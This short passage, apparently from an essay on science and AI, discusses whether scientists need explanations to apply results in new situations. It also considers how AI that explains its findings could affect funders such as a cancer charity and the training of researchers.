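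The facts still matter to both sides. If scientists turn out to need explanations to apply a result in new situations, the cancer charity has a practical reason to pay for explanations. If AI becomes good at explaining its results, people will less often have to choose between an answer and an explanation. Universities and funders would then have to decide how many people to train to follow explanations that machines can use without human help.
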